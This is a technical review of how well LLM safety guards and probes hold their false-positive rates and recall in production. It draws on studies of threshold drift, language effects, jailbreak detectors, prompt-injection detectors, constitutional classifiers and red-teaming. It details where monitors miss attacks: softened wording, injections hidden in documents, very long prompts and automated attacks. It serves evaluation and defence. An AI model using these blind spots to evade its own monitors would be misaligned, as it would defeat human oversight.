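*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* provides the most useful evidence on well-known guards. It set thresholds on 10,000 WildChat prompts and checked them on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts. This error is smaller than the ones above, and both datasets contain real conversations from public chat services.

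Getting back to 1% on LMSYS cost a lot of recall. The test had 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused when the wording was blunt but answered when it was softer. This is how many of them each guard missed:

| Guard | Missed, WildChat threshold | Missed, LMSYS threshold |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

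Qwen3Guard caught 99 of these requests when its threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate on one source of benign prompts, and 14 when it was set for the same rate on another. Only the benign prompts used to set the threshold differed. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers in place of personal information.

Scores from gpt-oss-safeguard, the reasoning guard in this test, cluster so close to 1 that its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate lay within $10^{-8}$ of 1. Numerical noise decided some verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of requests got a different verdict from one run to the next. Such a threshold would be hard to maintain even on identical traffic.

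Updating the protected model can also affect a guard that reads its responses, because the guard then receives different text. After *Lost in Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned the multilingual model Tiny Aya on harmless data, an unchanged guard flagged more of its answers. The increase was largest in Korean, which was missing from the training data. Human readers confirmed that harmful answers had increased, but the rise was only about 40% to 75% as large as the guard indicated. The guard also flagged more answers to harmless prompts.

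The worst reported failure of a threshold to transfer involves a guard that adds up risk over a whole conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one benchmark flagged all 120 benign ShareGPT conversations in a sample, while thresholds chosen on two versions of another benchmark flagged none of about 1,000.

Operators who use a hosted guard may also have to deal with changes they didn't make. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* tells developers that the company plans to upgrade the model continuously and that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC from 2024 tests for each of 13 categories but no FPR at any threshold, so developers have to measure FPR on their own traffic.

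### One threshold, many languages

An overall FPR can meet its target while the FPR for some users is far above it. If 5% of benign requests are in a language where the guard's FPR is 10%, and the FPR for all other requests is 0.53%, the overall rate is about 1%.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. One system, a toxicity classifier, gave these sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 41.9% of the French sentences and 57.8% of the Portuguese ones. The sentences are deliberately hard cases, so the rates would be much lower on ordinary text. Separate thresholds for each language could even out the false-positive rates, but they wouldn't make this classifier useful, because its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.64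 in every language.

The language of a request can change how often a guard blocks safe actions, even when it has no bearing on the correct verdict. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) studied guards that approve or block each action of an AI agent. The study translated only the user's request and kept the agent's actions and the labels identical. One guard, based on Nemotron 3.5, blocked 5.0 percentage points more of the safe actions when the request was in Amharic. Another, ShieldAgent, blocked 7.6 points fewer when it was in German. The effect on a single request could be much larger. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of the agent's steps that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

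A classifier with a lower FPR in one language may also miss more harmful text in that language. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged fewer of the harmless sentences in romanised Hindi (19.9%) than in English (26.2%), but it missed 77.1% of the implicit hate in Hindi, compared with 8.6% in English. Comparisons between languages should therefore report recall alongside the FPR. Small samples can also make error rates appear to differ between languages when they don't. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a guard has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the test has 100 cases per language, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance.

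### How benign are the benign prompts?

Nobody has checked every prompt in a large sample of real traffic, so researchers usually use other classifiers to identify the benign ones. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* starts from WildChat, drops conversations flagged as toxic, and treats the rest as benign, including any harmful prompts that the earlier classifiers missed.

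Harmful prompts mislabeled as benign can make a guard look worse than it is, and they affect better guards more. Suppose 50 of 10,000 "benign" prompts are really harmful, and a good guard gives all 50 very high scores. A threshold set for a 1% FPR flags 100 prompts, but only 50 of them are truly benign, so the true FPR is about 0.5%. If 100 of the prompts were harmful and scored just as high, the threshold would have to be above every truly benign prompt's score.

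Filtering can also make the FPR look too low. Suppose the filter wrongly removes 5% of the benign prompts because they mention something sensitive, and the guard would flag 20% of those. A threshold that flags 1% of the remaining prompts has a true FPR of $0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%$, nearly twice the 1% target. The WildChat filter also removed prompts longer than 512 tokens, which real users will still send.

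Even careful people disagree about borderline cases. Native French speakers labelled as hateful 55% of the French sentences that Sabadin and colleagues considered harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists benchmark labels that its developers reject, including a "harmful" label for "Tell me a joke about men". The developers applied their own guard's policy, and another company might reasonably keep that label. An FPR is therefore only meaningful together with the policy that defines a false positive.

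Checking even a small share of the presumed benign prompts helps a great deal, because only the highest-scoring ones affect a strict threshold. With 10,000 prompts and a 1% target, an operator can read the top 200 or so, remove any harmful ones and set the threshold again. When comparing two guards, reviewers should read the top prompts from both without knowing which guard flagged each one.

### Setting a threshold and keeping it current

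The best source of benign prompts is the service's own recent traffic. A new service without any can use real prompts from elsewhere. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds kept their false-positive rates more reliably, though not exactly, when moved between ToxicChat and WildChat than when moved from Dolly to either.

The operator then freezes the threshold and measures the realised FPR on a second source, with separate figures for each language and each large group of users. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial security product, applies one threshold with a target FPR of 1% to all its data sets. To test how well that threshold transfers, it also finds the threshold each source would need for the same FPR and reports the spread. The realised FPRs are easier to interpret than this spread, because a tiny difference in threshold can change the FPR a lot where scores cluster.

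After any update to the guard, the protected model or the prompt template, the operator should rerun a stored set of benign prompts. Since those prompts haven't changed, any change in the FPR must come from the system. Scoring fresh prompts with an unchanged system shows whether the traffic has changed. Between these checks, the operator can watch for problems without extra testing by tracking the share of all requests that the guard flags. When 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, nearly all flags at a 1% FPR are false alarms, so a jump in the flag rate from 1% to 3% means either that the threshold no longer keeps its FPR or that there is an unusual surge in harmful requests.

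Resetting a threshold is worthwhile only with enough prompts. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), researchers reset the thresholds of three guards so that each flagged one of 71 benign robot instructions. At one level of wording, Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.99 but flagged only 14% of the harmful instructions. Of the harmful runs, 85% got past it, with a confidence interval from 5% to 98%. The interval was this wide because one or two benign instructions determined the threshold.

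Resetting the threshold often is awkward if other software depends on the scores. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, solves this by converting each new model's raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means a 1% FPR and 0.5 always means 0.1%. Each release gets its own conversion, fitted on benign inputs, and the thresholds in other programs stay the same. Berlin fitted the conversion to 59,706 legitimate credit-card payments, and the 1% threshold flagged 1.02% of 139,315 others. Both groups were random parts of one data set, so the test didn't cover changes in benign traffic. Berlin assumes that such traffic is fairly stable compared with attacks. That may be true of card payments, but it is a less safe assumption for a chatbot whose users change with every new feature or market.

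## Which tests show that a guard will hold up in production?

No single test can show that a guard will hold up in production. Reviewers can count its false alarms by reading what it flagged, but the harmful requests it missed are scattered among millions of harmless ones, and nobody knows which they are. Operators therefore have to infer a guard's robustness from several narrower tests.

### What the flag rate leaves out

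The flag rate is the share of all requests that a guard flags. With $\pi$ for the base rate,

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi\cdot\text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

The operator sees only the left side. Suppose a guard flags 5,000 of 10 million requests, a flag rate of 0.05%. All three of these situations would produce that figure:

| Harmful requests | Recall | Correct flags | False alarms | FPR | Harmful requests missed |
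|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 4,200 | 0.042% | 200 |
| 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.010% | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.040% | 4,000 |

Reviewers who read all 5,000 flags could identify the middle row, where 80% of the flags are correct. The other two rows would still look alike, with 16% and 20% correct, although one guard catches four times as large a share of harmful requests as the other. To tell them apart, reviewers would have to read requests the guard passed. A random sample of 10,000 passed requests would contain about four harmful ones in the bottom row and probably none in the top row.

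A low flag rate puts an upper bound on the FPR, because false positives can't outnumber flags, but it doesn't measure recall.

### When the attacks change

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how a detector copes with jailbreaks that appear after its training. Their data set has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign WildChat prompts, all from between February and December 2023. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first month and tested it on the rest. They left one version fixed and retrained two others each week, adding that week's prompts to the training data. One of these used its own labels for the new prompts, and the other used correct labels.

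| Detector | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

In the final month, the fixed detector's recall was 97.5% at a 1% FPR and 94.5% at the stricter rate, while the self-labelling detector's was 99.7% at both. The benefit of retraining is clear only at the stricter rate, because at a 1% FPR the fixed detector's confidence interval is two points either way, which includes the self-labelling detector's result.

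These figures probably understate how fast a detector goes out of date. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten a day from 76 templates on a website and pairing each with a harmful request. They favoured templates that were popular or gaining votes, so popular ones recur, and many of the later attacks may use templates that were already in the detector's training data. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector.

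On two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful output. Self-labelling can't fix this, because a missed attack enters the next training set labelled as benign. A slower check, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. Self-labelling also needs enough correctly labelled data to start with. With only one week of it, self-labelling lowered recall at a 1% FPR from 98.0% to 97.5%.

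Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, changed the type of attack instead of the date. The study tests detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an application will read, such as an email. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts, which is only four prompts, and then kept it fixed. These are the recall and realised FPR on each type of attack:

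| Test set | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (benign part set the threshold) | 45.2% / 1.0% | 46.8% / 1.0% | 16.3% / 1.0% |
| Harmful content hidden in documents | 35.0% / 39.7% | 78.3% / 14.5% | 10.0% / 2.7% |
| Hidden instructions that change the task | 30.7% / 39.7% | 30.7% / 14.5% | 3.3% / 2.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 86.4% / 1.3% | 99.0% / 16.6% | 91.7% / 19.6% |

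All three detectors missed more than half of the direct injections even before anything changed. ProtectAI-v2 flagged a larger share of benign documents than of documents containing attacks. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because its AUROC on documents was below 0.5. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 99% of jailbreaks, but its FPR was 16.6%, far above the 1% target.

Recall at a fixed threshold depends on which attacks a test contains. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 47 of 60 documents with harmful content and 46 of 150 with task-changing instructions, or 44% overall. If the test had contained 150 documents with harmful content and 60 with task-changing instructions, the same detector would have caught about 65%. In production, attackers choose the mix, and they have an incentive to use the attacks that the detector misses.

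Biswas's recall figures are more useful than the paper's main claim, which is that the detectors give the attacks they miss an average probability of at least 0.99 of being benign. That high average mostly follows from the thresholds, which were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. Any missed attack had to score below 0.028, so the average could not have been lower than about 0.97.

Biswas also prompted a general-purpose Qwen model as a detector. Its AUROC on the task-changing instructions was 0.909, but at the fixed threshold it caught only 19.5% of them and flagged 0.1% of benign documents. Biswas attributes the low recall entirely to the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more, but an AUROC of 0.909 is compatible with poor recall at a 1% FPR, so part of the problem may also be that the model scores some benign documents above many of these instructions.

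### Catching what the model would have answered

Some attacks that a guard misses would have failed anyway. Biswas ran the document injections on two small Qwen models and found that 41% worked on one and 43% on the other. The detectors had missed between 53% and 98% of the injections that worked. The attacks they caught were no more likely to work than the ones they missed.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* applies the same idea to harmful requests. It has 647 of them, each in three wordings that differ in how openly they state the aim. The protected model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, responded eight times to each version, and a request counted as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 340 requests in the least explicit wording and only 12 in the most explicit. These are the results for the least explicit wording, with every threshold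 set to a 1% FPR on WildChat:

| Guard | Recall on requests the model refused | Recall on requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |

The two probes would rank first and second by recall on refused requests, but they caught fewer than half as many answered requests as the best guard did.

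Let $a$ be the share of harmful requests that the model would answer, and $T_a$ and $T_r$ the guard's recall on answered and refused requests. Then

$$\text{recall} = aT_a + (1-a)T_r, \qquad \text{harmful answers prevented} = aT_a,$$

with the second quantity as a share of all harmful requests. When a model refuses nearly everything in a test, $a$ is tiny and recall mostly measures agreement with the model. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the most explicit requests, about 640 of them. The model would have answered only 12, of which the guard caught nine.

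Catching a request the model would refuse can be useful, contrary to the study's claim that it adds nothing. A model that refused eight times may comply on the ninth attempt, after an update, or when someone adds a jailbreak that the guard still recognises. An operator who suspends accounts for repeated misuse also needs the flags. But these benefits are separate from stopping a harmful answer now, and ordinary recall doesn't distinguish between them.

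The evidence mostly suggests that guards did not pass the answered requests simply because those requests were milder. Averaged over the four text guards, recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones in all eight categories of harm. Of the 344 requests that the model answered only in softer wording, two automated graders agreed that 297 had received a harmful answer. The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard in the table is small enough to be due to chance, but in the middle wording that guard caught 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the answered ones.

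How much protection a guard adds also depends on the model it protects. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the least explicit requests, while Gemma answered 340. The text guards gave the same verdicts for both models, but they had many more harmful answers to prevent with Qwen3-32B. An operator who changes the protected model should measure the added protection again, even if the guard and its threshold stay the same.

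Adding a second guard rarely helped. Two guards that each flag 1% of benign prompts can together flag up to 2%, so each needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined rate within a 1% limit. Under that limit, when a flag from either guard counted, the best pair missed 163 of the 344 requests. That was no better than the best single guard, which missed 153 according to one of the study's tables and 162 according to another. Averaging two guards' scores beat the best single guard for only one of 21 pairs, which missed 133 requests.

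Fine-tuning worked much better, but the usual test of false positives missed a problem with it. Training Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings raised its recall on answered requests it hadn't seen from 24% to 98%. The guard still flagged only 0.7% of ordinary benign prompts, but it flagged 16.1% when those prompts were worded indirectly. It had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Training on benign prompts in the same three wordings cut that rate to 1.1% and left recall at 89%. A benign test set can miss this kind of shortcut unless it includes the same styles of writing as the harmful one.

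### Nineteen conversations

Anthropic has published results from live traffic for guards that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one guard for prompts and one for responses, using synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and forbid. They tried combinations of thresholds and chose the one with the highest recall on a set of jailbreaks, subject to three limits:

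- on multi-turn WildChat conversations, an FPR at most 0.5 percentage points higher than without the guards;
- on single WildChat prompts, an FPR of at most 5%;
- on OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that look harmful, an FPR at most 5 points higher than without the guards.

With these thresholds, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types not used in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

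That increase in refusals amounts to 19 conversations. Treated as a simple count, it has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 0.6%, or 20,000 to 60,000 extra refusals per 10 million conversations. The increase is not a false-positive rate, because some of the 19 conversations may have been harmful. A person could read them all in an afternoon to find out.

Red-teamers, people whom a developer invites to try to break a system, spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. They failed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. The 0.38% comes from later guards that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Red-teamers didn't attack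 either of these later versions.

### A month in the shadows

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor, a cascade that starts with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cascade ran in shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

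Shadow deployment is a safe way to measure a guard's flag rate on real traffic, because the guard blocks nobody even if its threshold is badly chosen. But attackers who are never blocked have no reason to change their methods, so shadow deployment can't show how they will respond once the guard starts blocking them.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. Their own table gives a closer comparison, because it includes a later version of the first-generation design:

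| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads prompt and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

By this measure the new system refuses about a third less than the first-generation design and slightly more than the two in between. Its clearest advantage is that it needs only about an eighth as much computation as the two-stage cascade and a fortieth as much as the single guard. The refusal rates come from different models and periods, so small differences between them may reflect the traffic.

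All four rates are very low, but these guards screen for a narrow range of harms that few users ask about. A guard that also screens for harassment or sexual content would encounter many more borderline cases and would probably not reach a rate of 0.05% at a useful recall.

### How much can red-teamers prove?

Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one such attack. No red-teamer got all eight answers.

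One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but a count of one is weak evidence. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first-generation design, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, that chance would be 48%. The results therefore suggest that the final system is better than the first generation, but they give almost no evidence that it is better than the systems in between. Even these comparisons assume that attempts are independent, and one person's attempts usually aren't. The rewards and half of the questions also changed between campaigns.

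The outcome also depends on who is attacking. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A claim that red-teamers found no universal jailbreak should therefore include how many people tried, how many hours they spent, which tools they used and what rewards they were offered.

Red-teaming can still find failures that no benchmark would. One report to Sharma and colleagues looked like a universal jailbreak, but the guard had correctly flagged the response. A bug then let the model send up to 128 more tokens. Testing the guard without the rest of the product would not have revealed the bug.

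A weak grading method can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Many of the best-scoring reports in the first campaign exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues think many of these reports were much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied.

### Google's probes for Gemini

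Google also uses probes in production, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds by weighing false positives against missed harmful requests instead of fixing an FPR. They treated a one-point rise in the FPR on ordinary traffic as equal to a ten-point fall in recall. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, this means accepting about 100 false alarms to catch one more harmful request.

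They then tested each classifier on several kinds of traffic and attack, keeping its threshold fixed. The table compares the attention probe, an existing design, with the new probe they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

| | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, ordinary coding prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| FPR, very long coding prompts | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
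| FPR, benign security questions | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Recall, short attacks | 90.0% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Recall, very long attacks | 12.1% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Recall, attacks over several turns | 64.1% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Recall, automated red-teaming | 56.6% | 57.5% | 79.4% |

A low flag rate is weak evidence that a guard catches attacks. The attention probe had an excellent FPR on both kinds of coding prompt and caught 90% of short attacks, but it missed 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. An operator watching live traffic would have seen nothing wrong. The selected probe fixed the problem with long prompts without training on them, but it raised slightly more false alarms on ordinary coding.

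These tests used samples and constructed prompts, so their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's flag rates. The selected probe's false-alarm rate was 0.7% on coding prompts, but it would be far higher on a service used mostly by security professionals.

Developers can also replay past conversations before a launch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new GPT-5-series models will misbehave. An operator could estimate a new guard's flag rate in the same way, although the paper studies models rather than guards. The sample leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, so a flag rate measured on it might not hold for them.

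### Matching the test to the claim

Results from different tests support one another only if they come from the same guard at the same threshold. Otherwise, a developer could report the robustness of a strict version and the refusal rate of a lenient one, even though no user would get both.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on a benchmark | The guard's default verdicts mostly match the labels | Recall at a stricter threshold |
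| Recall at 1% FPR on a benchmark | The guard ranks many of that benchmark's harmful inputs above nearly all its benign ones | Whether the threshold works on other data |
| Fixed threshold on later traffic | The FPR holds as traffic changes, and so does recall on later attacks if someone has labelled them | Attacks that nobody has recognised |
| Recall by attack type at one threshold | The guard has no large blind spot among the types tested | How often attackers will use each type, and what they will invent |
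| Catches beyond the model's refusals | The guard prevents harmful answers that this model would have given | Its value for another model, or against a new jailbreak |
| Shadow deployment | The flag rate, and therefore the FPR, is low on current traffic | Recall, and how attackers will react to being blocked |
| Red-teaming | Getting past the whole system took these people a certain amount of effort | What attackers with more time, skill or better tools could do |
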